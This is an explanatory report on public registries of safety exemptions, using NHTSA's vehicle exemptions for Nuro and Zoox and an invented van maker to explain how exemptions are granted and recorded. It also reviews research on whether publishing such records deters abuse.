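# Public registries of safety exemptions granted to AI developers

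## What a safety exemption is and how registries record it

A safety exemption is a decision that frees a named party, usually a company, from a safety rule. Regulators grant exemptions to carmakers, airlines, mine operators and shippers of hazardous cargo, mostly for a limited time and in return for a substitute safeguard. Some regulators publish every exemption with its reasons, while others release only totals or keep the decisions private. An exemption registry is a public, searchable record with one entry for each exemption. Governments have begun to grant similar exemptions to AI developers and must also decide what to publish about them.

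### One exemption from request to expiry

An invented company, Tarn, builds an electric delivery van with no driver and no seats. US vehicle standards require mirrors and a windshield of approved safety glass. Tarn wants to leave both out, so it applies for an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, the regulation published online in the government's eCFR, requires Tarn to name the standards it wants to be exempt from, state for how long, pick one of four legal grounds and explain why the public would benefit. Tarn picks the ground for low-emission vehicles, so it must show that leaving out the mirrors and windshield would not unreasonably lower the van's safety. It may ask NHTSA to withhold trade secrets.

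NHTSA announces the request in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. A cyclists' group asks how the van detects a bicycle coming up alongside. NHTSA reviews the file and decides, and it must publish its reasons whether it grants or denies the request. Tarn gets its exemption for two years, the maximum on this ground, and for no more than 2,500 vans a year. Cameras and other sensors replace the mirrors. As conditions of the exemption, NHTSA requires Tarn to report any crash within 24 hours and to be able to halt the whole fleet. Every van carries a label with the exemption number.

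The permission to build these vans lapses after two years. If Tarn files a proper renewal request at least 60 days before then, the permission continues until NHTSA rules on the request. Under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the time limit applies to manufacture, so vans already on the road may stay there, but the conditions apply to each vehicle for life. NHTSA can also end an exemption early if the exemption no longer serves the public interest or if the applicant obtained it with false or misleading information.

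Tarn's van resembles a real driverless delivery vehicle, Nuro's R2X. Nuro petitioned NHTSA for an exemption in October 2018, and the agency granted it in February 2020 under the number EX 20-01. *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) exempts the R2X from the mirror and windshield requirements and from a rule on how long a backup-camera image may stay on screen.

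### Other ways out of a rule

In both cases an official decided in advance about one applicant. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) covers only relief that an agency grants beforehand, not a decision after the fact to leave a violation unpursued. ACUS uses "waiver" for relief that Congress expressly authorised and "exemption" for relief under implied authority. Agencies do not follow this distinction. NHTSA's exemptions, for example, are expressly authorised by statute, so ACUS would call them waivers.

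A categorical exclusion frees a whole class of products from certain requirements, and nobody has to apply for it. In 1998 NHTSA created a class for small, light vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 miles per hour, such as the golf-cart-sized cars used in planned communities. They have to meet only one safety standard, while ordinary cars must meet many. Readers of a registry need to know about such classes because they affect which exemptions a developer has to request. Nuro's vehicle belonged to this class, whose standard does not require a steering wheel or pedals. Nuro therefore needed permission to leave out mirrors but not to leave out manual controls, which is arguably the larger departure from an ordinary car. When Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox wanted to put a passenger car without manual controls into commercial service, it needed relief from parts of eight standards, which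 NHTSA (2026) granted from July 31, 2026.

A self-exemption is a company's own decision, allowed by law, that a rule does not apply to its product. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a rival of Tarn could measure its van, find it just inside the speed and weight limits, and treat it as a low-speed vehicle. The rival would then avoid most standards without asking anyone, and the regulator might not find out unless it checked. Zoox did something similar when it certified its own robotaxi, although it claimed to comply with the standards, not to be outside them. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification in March 2023, inspected two vehicles and reported multiple apparent noncompliances in December 2024. Zoox then decided to apply for an exemption. It had suggested that NHTSA could clear up doubts about driver's seats and manual controls by interpreting the existing standards,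 but NHTSA's position was that Zoox needed an exemption. The choice matters to outsiders because an interpretation would have had no expiry date or reporting duties.

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule that still formally applies. Agencies sometimes announce a period in which they will not pursue non-compliance, as the Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (2014) describes, but more often they announce nothing. Nielson (2018), in *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*, surveyed nine US agencies, including the regulator of trucks and buses. In fiscal year 2016, that agency carried out almost 8,000 investigations and found violations in almost every one. It issued about 4,400 notices alleging violations and ended more than 3,000 other investigations without one. Unlike an exemption,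 non-enforcement did not make the conduct in those cases lawful. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have presumed that they cannot review a decision not to prosecute, but a party with standing can challenge permission that an agency gave in advance, such as an exemption.

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which companies test products under supervision, often with some rules or penalties lifted. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* cites a count of over 60 sandboxes worldwide for AI, data and technology by February 2025. A sandbox does not have to include exemptions. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, expert testers examine generative AI applications for faults such as data leaks, and the benefit to the company is the testing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) designed a scheme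 that did include legal relief, under which a financial company could, for a limited time and on agreed terms, try out new customer disclosures that the law would otherwise forbid.

### Why safety law allows exemptions

Most safety rules specify a piece of equipment or a distance, and their writers had a particular vehicle or product design in mind. In its reasoning on Nuro's R2X, NHTSA noted that mirrors help a human driver see and safety glass protects people inside the vehicle, but the R2X has no driver and carries only cargo. Exterior mirrors can also strike people on the street, so compliance might have made the vehicle slightly more dangerous. In NHTSA's announcement, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao said that such features "no longer make sense" on a vehicle of this kind. The exemption procedure can also become outdated. NHTSA (2025) told manufacturers that its own process "was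 designed for traditional vehicles".

Old rules can work poorly in established industries too. US coal mines must keep a protective zone around oil and gas wells, because mining can cause sparks. According to Nielson, a mine can apply to dig closer if it proves that its method is at least as safe, or on the ground that following the rule exactly would make that particular mine less safe.

Regulators also grant exemptions when the need is urgent. After Hurricane Sandy, the federal transit regulator issued blanket waivers of several requirements, which covered everyone affected without an application, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018). This is unusual, as the agencies in Nielson's survey almost never grant relief without a request. In medicine, the urgent case is typically a single patient who cannot wait for a drug's approval.

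Exemptions can also produce evidence for a better rule. A manufacturer that asks NHTSA for an exemption to test a new safety feature has to state whether, when the exemption ends, it will conform to the standard, seek another exemption, or petition to change the standard. Agencies sometimes work on rule changes around the same time as they grant exemptions. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), NHTSA proposed in June 2026, a month before the Zoox grant, to allow robotaxis generally to operate without brake pedals. But the OECD reports that turning sandbox results into better regulation remains difficult even in Korea, which has long experience with such experiments.

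One of the four grounds for exemption in US vehicle law, substantial economic hardship, fits none of these reasons. A manufacturer that makes no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can apply on this ground if it has tried in good faith to comply. NHTSA must still find the exemption consistent with the public interest and the aims of the safety statute. A hardship exemption can last three years, compared with two years for a company that proves its vehicle is equally safe.

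### What the public can see

The fullest record is the docket, the public file of one application. Zoox's docket contains its application, its answers to NHTSA's questions, the owner's manual and a guide for emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) invited comments until April 10, 2026, on the merits of the application and on what conditions to attach. Under the regulation, the public can also inspect any memoranda of informal meetings between the agency and the applicant. Outsiders can use a docket to check whether the evidence supports the agency's reasons and whether the agency answered its critics. The public file may be incomplete, though, because a company may lawfully ask the regulator to withhold confidential business information. NHTSA posted Zoox's application with redactions. A docket can also be updated after the exemption is granted. NHTSA now plans to adjust some conditions over time through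 what it calls operational authorisations, and to file each one in the docket.

A docket covers one case, so an outsider who wants to compare cases needs a registry with an entry for each exemption. The CFPB's plan for its disclosure trials shows what an entry might include: the company's name, what it may do differently, the purpose and duration, the scope of the waiver and the reasons for it. Anyone can use such entries to count grants by company, see when each one expires, and ask why two similar applicants got different terms. They cannot test the evidence behind a grant, and they can see who was turned away only if the regulator also lists refusals. The US mine safety regulator publishes every petition and every grant in the Federal Register, and all its decisions, including refusals, on its website.

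An aggregate report gives totals but does not list individual exemptions. Readers can use it to check volume, trends, and the share of requests that succeed, though these figures can mislead. The mine safety regulator grants around 36% of requests, but this rate can make it seem stricter than it is because, according to Nielson, applicants withdraw many of the other requests before any refusal. Totals also do not show who benefits. If established firms make 80 requests and newcomers make 20, the published approval rate would be 75% whether the regulator approved 60 requests from established firms and 15 from newcomers, which is 75% of each group, or 75 from established firms and none from newcomers.

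The weakest form of disclosure requires the company's consent. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach to final reports on AI sandbox tests, which can become public only if the company and the authority both agree. Outsiders can draw no conclusion from a missing entry, since it may mean that no exemption exists or that its holder did not agree to publication. The published cases will probably make the scheme look better than it is, because companies have most reason to agree when a test went well. Some regulators disclose even less. The US alcohol and tobacco tax bureau approves about 85% of the requests it gets, fewer than 25 a year, and says tax confidentiality law generally prevents it from publishing them.

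Openness may discourage companies from seeking exemptions. When Nielson wrote, no company had used the CFPB's disclosure trials. Officials did not know why, and fear of public scrutiny was one of several possible explanations.

### What counts as abuse

Abuse means granting or using an exemption for reasons its legal test does not allow, or breaking its conditions. Whether or not it deters abuse, a public record can help outsiders detect it, though the records they need depend on the kind of abuse.

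Favouritism means granting relief based on who asks. In the standard American cautionary case, a party to a telecommunications dispute missed a deadline because it sent one cheque instead of two and underpaid the fee by $5. The Federal Communications Commission excused the lapse, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2008, reasoning that an agency that need not explain its exceptions can excuse the parties it "likes". Unequal results alone do not prove favouritism. The commission once gave many, but not all, phone companies extra time to offer handsets that work with hearing aids, and the court upheld the refusals because the commission had explained that the rejected companies had not tried hard enough. Outsiders therefore need a registry to see that applicants were treated differently, and published reasons to judge whether the difference was justified.

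An exemption has weak grounds when the evidence for it doesn't meet the legal test. The mine safety regulator guards against this by sending investigators to the mine before it decides. Outsiders have only the docket, which may not be enough to judge the evidence if the company has had its test results redacted.

A registry that records only the grant of an exemption cannot show whether the developer later broke its conditions. Nuro's public exemption terms, for example, required it to report to NHTSA every 90 days on miles driven, traffic violations and remote takeovers, but a registry would need a separate entry to show whether it did. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) provides a rare public example of a condition being applied. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove through heavy smoke into an active fire scene. The company told NHTSA five days later, as an earlier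 exemption required, and the incident became public through a recall filing. The sanction for breaking a condition can be severe. In an interview reported by Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said of the later commercial exemption that the agency can "pull the exemption" over major safety issues.

An exemption that is renewed repeatedly becomes the ordinary rule for whoever holds it. Renewals are common. The US regulator of hazardous cargo receives over 1,800 waiver requests a year, and almost half are for renewal. Many have an innocent explanation. For example, truck drivers who cannot pass the federal hearing test can get two-year exemptions, a period that Federal Register (2026) ties to the life of a driver's medical certificate, and a driver with permanent hearing loss will naturally apply again. Renewal becomes a problem when an agency keeps granting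 it because that is easier than changing the rule. Competitors without an exemption must still meet a requirement that the agency itself no longer thinks necessary, and the public never gets to comment on the new policy as a whole. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom Nielson cites, suspects that agencies may even write rules that are too strict because they know they can excuse people later, which leaves companies dependent on official goodwill. ACUS recommends that an agency consider revising a regulation once it has approved many similar exemptions. Outsiders can press for that only if they can see how often exemptions have been renewed, so each renewal needs a link to the grant it extends.

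## Why publication might deter abuse, and what disclosure studies found

A registry deters abuse only if the people who grant or use exemptions expect the published entry to cause them trouble. Suppose an NHTSA official approves Tarn's van although the company's tests do not show that its cameras detect cyclists reliably. For publication to have prevented this, five things have to be true:

1. The grant is visible to outsiders.
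2. Someone outside the agency reads it.
3. That reader can recognise that the evidence is too weak.
4. A cost follows for the official or for Tarn, such as a lost court case, a cancelled exemption or lost customers.
5. The official or Tarn foresaw this cost before acting.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, but mostly on safety penalties, injury records, hygiene grades and overdue trial results, and not on exemption registries. Their findings about who reads public records and what makes readers act should apply reasonably well to these registries. The effect sizes probably won't carry over, because a safety penalty is inherently bad news for a company, while an exemption is lawful and may be entirely proper.

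### When abuse pays

Some simple arithmetic explains how a registry could attract many readers and still deter nobody. Abuse pays when

gain > chance of examination × chance of recognition × loss

The chance of recognition is the chance that someone who examines an abusive grant sees what is wrong with it. The loss is what the abuser then suffers. Suppose the gain is 10 and the loss is 100, in any unit.

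| Chance of examination | Chance of recognition | Expected loss | Does abuse pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | No |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | Breaks even |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

An unpublished file might have a 0.02 chance of being examined. If a registry raises that chance to 0.5, the expected loss from abuse rises from 0.2 to 5, which is still less than the gain. If readers also recognise abuse with probability 0.4, the expected loss rises to 20 and exceeds the gain. If recognition stays at 0.1, the expected loss only equals the gain even when outsiders examine every grant. Perfect recognition also helps little if hardly anyone examines the grants, and neither examination nor recognition deters abuse if nobody imposes a loss on the abuser.

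The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that abusers know them, but real officials and companies have to guess. It also leaves out honest applicants, whom a careless reader of the registry may accuse of abuse.

### Moving abuse out of sight

Publication may displace abuse instead of stopping it, moving it from the published route to a less visible one that gives the same relief. If Tarn faces an expected loss of 20 in the registry, it may ask NHTSA for a favourable interpretation of the standard, or leave out the mirrors and hope the agency does not enforce the rule. Suppose outsiders have a 0.02 chance of examining that arrangement and a 0.1 chance of recognising the abuse if they do. The expected loss is then 0.2, and Tarn keeps 9.8 of its gain of 10. It will switch unless the less visible route brings other losses of more than 9.8. The registry would then contain fewer bad exemptions,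 which an outsider might take for success, even though just as many unsafe vans would be on the road.

Switching has drawbacks. Non-enforcement leaves the van unlawful, which may put off insurers and buyers, and an interpretation is possible only if the standard's wording allows it. The amount of displacement therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, which varies from one law to another.

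Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found signs of displacement in an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road of sand, rock and gravel with government money. Before construction began, a random selection of villages learned that the national audit agency would audit their project. Their chance of an audit rose from about 4% to essentially 100%. The auditors later read out their findings at an open village meeting. To measure theft independently, Olken's team of engineers and surveyors dug core samples from the finished roads and asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with what the village reported spending.

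The audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. But project officials in the audited villages gave more of the paid jobs to their own relatives, which Olken reads as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. The replacement was only partial, since less money went missing on both materials and labour. The audited villages got both an official inspection and a public reading, so the reduction cannot be attributed entirely to publicity.

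### Who reads the record

Everyone benefits when somebody scrutinises a public project, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Olken tested this too. The villages already held meetings where project officials had to account for the money, but only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came, most of them from the village elite. In some villages the research team handed out hundreds of invitations, and attendance rose by about 40%. In others it added an anonymous comment form, and an enumerator summarised the replies at the meeting.

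Neither measure clearly reduced missing spending overall. The invitations substantially reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up about three quarters of costs. Olken's explanation is that villagers had a strong personal interest in whether the project paid its workers, while nobody in particular lost out when materials went missing. Village officials tended to give the comment forms to their own supporters, so the forms helped only where schools distributed all of them.

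This suggests that the people who read exemption entries most carefully will be those with something of their own at stake. A rival that has paid to fit mirrors has a reason to study Tarn's entry. A single cyclist has much less reason, although a cyclists' group can read on behalf of thousands. But rivals may object to a sound exemption as readily as to a bad one, and may keep quiet about a bad one if they hope to get the same terms.

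Official checks may also discourage outside readers. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that the invitations and comment forms had a large effect on missing spending in villages without a planned audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people monitor less when a credible official check is in place. If they are right, outside readers are most useful where the regulator checks least, and a regulator that announces a strong audit programme should not count on the public to catch what its auditors miss.

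Readership also depends on where a record appears. US mine operators must report safety information to the mine safety regulator, which publishes it online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to repeat the information in their financial reports. They must also make a separate filing when they receive an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. Because the records were already public, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could estimate the effect of the extra publication by comparing mines whose owners had to make the SEC filings with mines whose owners did not.

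According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an account from the business school where three of the four researchers worked, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. The improvement came with a 0.9% fall in labour productivity. The pressure seems to have come from investors. After an imminent danger order, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when the company made an SEC filing as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse when there was a filing.

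This is partly good news for registries, because it means that a dull government record can change behaviour once it reaches people who care about it. But companies that file with the SEC differ from those that don't, and other pressures on listed companies after 2010 could have caused some of the change. A company with no outside shareholders would not face this kind of pressure from investors.

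Restaurant customers respond to placement in a similar way. San Francisco was already scoring restaurants for hygiene when it worked with the review site Yelp to display the scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a 12% fall in purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert for the worst performers brought a further 9% fall, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to get a second one. Few people choose a delivery van the way they choose a restaurant, but a label on the van or a notice to local authorities might reach people who would never search a federal database.

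### Recognising abuse

Olken's audits come close to testing the row of the table above in which outsiders examine everything but recognise little. The chance of an audit rose about 25-fold, yet almost 20% of spending was still missing in audited villages. Most of the auditors' findings were procedural and would not have proved a crime. The engineers could estimate the theft because they dug up the road and measured the materials in it. Readers of an exemption registry have only documents, so they are usually worse placed to detect abuse than either the auditors or the engineers.

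One response is to make the record simple enough for anybody to understand. Los Angeles County did this in January 1998 when it introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Their study became the standard example of disclosure that works. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that someone cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

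Ho and his co-authors reproduced the 20% result with the original method, then expanded the data from five years to 26. The longer series shows that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced grades. Admissions in the county peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. Ho and his co-authors found almost the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading. The method also depended on the assumption that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. They found that this assumption was wrong, and the effect disappeared once they corrected it.

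Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to California as a whole. They conceded that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, since restaurant chains and customers cross county lines, but the neighbours would have had to improve about as much as Los Angeles without posting grades. The outbreak explains the same pattern more simply, so the 20% figure is weak support for disclosure. Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and customers.

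Higher scores need not mean cleaner kitchens. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Daniel Ho of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems with how grading was designed and carried out. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure policies, summarises them as grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. An inspector can raise a published grade without anything changing in the kitchen. Similarly, an agency that writes its own registry entries can state in every one that the substitute safeguard is adequate, if that statement is all outsiders look for.

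Even an apparently simple breach can be hard to identify from a public record. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's main completion date. To tell whether a missing result is a breach, readers have to know whether the law covers the trial. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) had to leave out some trials because the registry withholds, for commercial confidentiality, whether a trial belongs to an application for a new drug or an experimental device.

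The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which enforces the rule, reported an internal analysis that found no results for 29.6% of the studies the rule very probably covers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026) notes that a widely used independent tracker puts the figure at 21.5%. TranspariMED, a campaign group, blames the wording of the law, which requires the FDA to search each trial's files to establish whether the duty applies. Most conditions on an exemption should be easier to check than this if the registry entry states what the company must report and when, because the reader would not have to work out whether the company has a duty to report.

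### Public breaches without penalties

Clinical trials are also the best example of what happens when outsiders can see a breach but regulators don't appear to penalize it. The first trials under the FDA's clarified rules were due to report in January 2018. By September 2019, 4,209 trials had passed their deadline. DeVito and colleagues found that only 40.9% of them had reported on time and 63.8% had reported at all. Monthly compliance did not improve after July 2018, although the registry was public throughout. The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. The researchers estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no fines and no public record of enforcement action under the clarified rules.

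The FDA has done more since, mostly by letter. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026), the lawyers Wicks and Clissold counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 but only eight formal notices of noncompliance. The enforcement table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page also listed eight, the earliest from April 2021, none with a penalty. In October 2026 the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*, 2026). According to TranspariMED's account, updated in November 2026, the FDA has never imposed a fine.

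The duty to publish may have had some effect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that 46% of a sample of university trials had posted summary results, compared with 77% of trials under a federal reporting mandate. The researchers infer that a mandate seems to increase reporting even when nobody enforces the fines. The law is unlikely to explain the whole 31-point gap, because trials under a mandate may differ in other ways, such as having better-funded sponsors. DeVito and his co-authors found that experience made a large difference, with the odds of reporting on time almost 12 times higher for sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest.

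That pattern fits what Wicks and Clissold describe from their own practice. They think some sponsors may hide bad results, but most late reports come from overlooked deadlines, staff turnover or confusion over who is responsible. In some cases the original sponsor no longer exists. The model above describes someone who weighs a gain against a loss, so it hardly applies to a sponsor that has forgotten its deadline. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects the FDA's reminders to bring in hundreds of missing results because similar prompts from European regulators have worked well. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led a petition asking the FDA to impose fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

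An exemption registry would probably contain both accidental and deliberate failures to report. If a developer misses a quarterly report because the responsible engineer has left, a public due date may be enough of a reminder. But a developer that withholds the report because it contains three crashes will respond only if it expects to lose something, and the record of clinical trial reporting gives little reason to think that exposure alone would be enough.

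### When one company's exposure warns others

The clearest evidence that companies expect publicity to hurt them comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a set amount, $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but in a region with the lower cutoff OSHA was considerably more likely to publicise the $41,000 case. In an earlier version with the same title, Johnson (2017) estimated this increase at 25 to 30 percentage points. It fell short of 100 points because regional offices followed the rule loosely.

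Johnson then looked at later inspections of other workplaces within five kilometres and in the same sector. Without a press release, inspectors found an average of about 2.4 violations. A press release reduced that by about 1.7, or 73%. The improvement appeared at once and lasted for the three years Johnson followed. Serious accidents also became less common. Workplaces in other sectors did not change, even those nearby.

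Several checks make chance an unlikely explanation. The effect was the same when Johnson counted only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, so press releases did not merely change who complained. It disappeared when he replaced the real cutoff with false ones. Companies could not easily have kept their penalties just below the cutoff, because OSHA had disclosed it only to its own staff.

Estimates of the overall benefit are less settled. The number of extra inspections OSHA would need to match one press release rose from at least 40 in the 2017 version to 210 in the published version. Slides from Johnson (2022), in *Regulation by Shaming*, give a figure of over 200 alongside effects that extend to 50 kilometres, so much of the increase probably comes from counting workplaces over a wider area. The results also cover only states where federal OSHA does the inspections, and the penalties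 near the cutoff were in roughly the top 1%.

Johnson attributes the change to managers' fear of their own workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper, reports that workplaces improved where unions were strong and did not improve where they were weak. According to Johnson's slides, the effects were also larger in places with robust local newspapers. Fear of OSHA itself does not seem to be the main reason. If managers had read the press releases as a sign of which standards OSHA was enforcing, they should have fixed violations of those standards first, but other violations fell at least as much.

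An exemption registry would start from a much weaker position than OSHA's press releases. Before OSHA sent a release to local papers and trade journals, an inspector had visited the workplace, recognised the violations and set a penalty. In the model's terms, somebody had already examined the case and recognised the problem. Johnson's study is therefore strong evidence that companies respond when they see a similar company penalised for a proven violation, but it is no evidence that publishing thousands of unexamined grants would lead anyone to find the bad ones. A regulator that wants the same effect from a registry could publicise the cases in which it cancels an exemption or finds that a developer has broken a condition, and send them to competitors and the trade press.

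### Cautious officials and ordinary exceptions

Officials who foresee criticism may also refuse exemptions that they ought to grant. The best-known theoretical account of this problem is the economist Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). In Prat's model, an expert acts for someone else and wants to seem able. Observers may see the expert's decision, its result, or both. If they see the decision itself, the expert has a reason to ignore private knowledge and do what people expect an able expert to do. Decisions can then get worse, and observers learn less about who is able because everyone acts alike. Revealing results causes much less of a problem, because an expert can look good on results only by getting them right.

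An NHTSA engineer might have good technical reasons to think that Tarn's van is safe without mirrors, but know that most people would expect a careful regulator to refuse the exemption. Suppose outsiders examine half of all grants and wrongly denounce one in 20 of the sound ones they examine, and each denunciation does the official 100 units of harm. The expected harm to the official from a sound grant is then 0.5 × 0.05 × 100, or 2.5 units. Tarn and its customers get the benefit of the exemption, so an official who cares mainly about reputation will refuse. Prat's result is theoretical, and whether it applies depends on how much officials know that outsiders do not. But it gives a reason to publish crash reports and other results alongside the grants, and to make officials explain refusals as well, so that refusing is not automatically the safe choice.

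Legal scholars disagree about whether frequent exemptions are a sign of trouble. Peter Schuck's *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (1984) examined how the US Department of Energy handled requests for exceptions from its oil price and allocation rules. Case-by-case relief can be fairer to a company that a general rule hits unusually hard. But such decisions, like repeated renewals, can add up to a policy that nobody debated as a whole.

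David Barron and Todd Rakoff took a more favourable view in *In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013). They wrote about statutes, such as the No Child Left Behind Act on schools, that set detailed requirements but let an agency waive them on a large scale. They argued that this lets the government update stale laws when Congress is deadlocked, and that the original requirements remain as a baseline for judging the agency's actions. On this view, an agency that grants many waivers may be doing what Congress intended, and a registry reader who treats every exemption as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

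If exemptions can be ordinary policy, publication may make them more common. Nearby companies learned from OSHA's press releases that violations could be costly, whereas Tarn's rivals would learn from the entry for a successful application that relief is available and which arguments won it. They may copy the application, and officials may find it harder to refuse the tenth request after publishing nine approvals. This would be a good outcome if the first grant was sound, because small companies without well-connected lawyers could then get the same terms as Tarn. If the first grant was weak, the registry would help spread the mistake. None of the disclosure studies measured this effect, and a count of grants could not show whether it was good or bad, since the count would rise in both cases.

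## Vehicle safety exemptions in the United States

A carmaker whose vehicle fails a US safety standard can ask NHTSA for relief in three main ways. In two, the public learns of the request before the agency decides, but in the third, outsiders usually learn of an exemption only after NHTSA has issued it. A carmaker can also certify that its vehicle complies and wait to see whether NHTSA disagrees. Since 2022, Zoox has tried three of these four options on essentially the same vehicle, and each left a very different public record.

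### What each route publishes

Tarn's van went through Part 555 of the federal regulations, the normal route for a company that wants to sell non-compliant vehicles or charge for rides in them. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, provides for no formal hearing and sets no deadline for a decision. Anyone may ask in writing to discuss an application with an official, and anyone may later petition NHTSA to change or end an exemption.

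The Automated Vehicle Exemption Program (AVEP) is quicker and more private. It rests on a separate section of the statute, which lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for seven purposes, including research, demonstrations and racing. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency typically discusses the request with the applicant and then sends a decision letter, which includes any conditions if it grants the exemption. There is no comment period. Until April 2025 NHTSA offered these exemptions only for imported vehicles, so companies that built their prototypes in the United States could not use this faster route.

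From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA issued AVEP exemptions for more than 460 imported vehicles to over 40 applicants, for use in more than 130 cities. NHTSA (2025) reported 347 vehicles through 2024, so if both counts use the same method, the agency exempted more than 110 in 2025. Neither total shows how many applicants NHTSA rejected or how the vehicles were divided among companies.

The third route is for mistakes that a company finds after it has certified a vehicle. Suppose Tarn finds that it printed a required label in slightly undersized letters on 400 vans. It would normally have to recall them, but it can petition NHTSA to find that the noncompliance is inconsequential to safety. NHTSA publishes the petition, takes comments and publishes its decision with reasons. If NHTSA agrees, Tarn need not notify the owners or fix the vans. NHTSA has repeatedly said that companies will find it harder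 to prove that a noncompliance is inconsequential when it involves a performance requirement, such as braking distance, than when it involves a label.

| Route | Public before the decision | Public after the decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 555 exemption | Redacted application and comment period | Grant or denial, with reasons | On most grounds, two years and 2,500 vehicles a year |
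| AVEP exemption | No notice or comment period | Decision letter, sometimes redacted | Research, demonstration and similar purposes |
| Inconsequentiality petition | Petition and comment period | Grant or denial, with reasons | Vehicles with a noncompliance the company has already found |
| Self-certification | Nothing | Nothing, unless NHTSA investigates | The vehicle must actually comply |

### Zoox certifies its own robotaxi

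On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified that a passenger vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals met every applicable standard. It announced this in a press release, which is probably unusual and made the claim easy to notice. In September, NHTSA ordered the company to explain the certification, quoting Zoox's statement that its team had relied on physical tests, computer simulations and engineering analyses.

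The answers did not settle the matter. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the notice that opened the audit, covered a single vehicle. The agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on its own test procedures, or on its own judgement that some standards did not apply to such an unusual design. A company that decides some standards do not apply to its vehicle has exempted itself from them, even if it says the vehicle complies.

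The audit stayed open for 29 months and by the end covered 64 vehicles. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), sent that June, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith and on a reasonable reading of the standards. It asked for a demonstration exemption "in order to resolve this matter", on the understanding that its robotaxis would stay on the road while NHTSA considered the request. Zoox expected a grant to resolve the audit fully.

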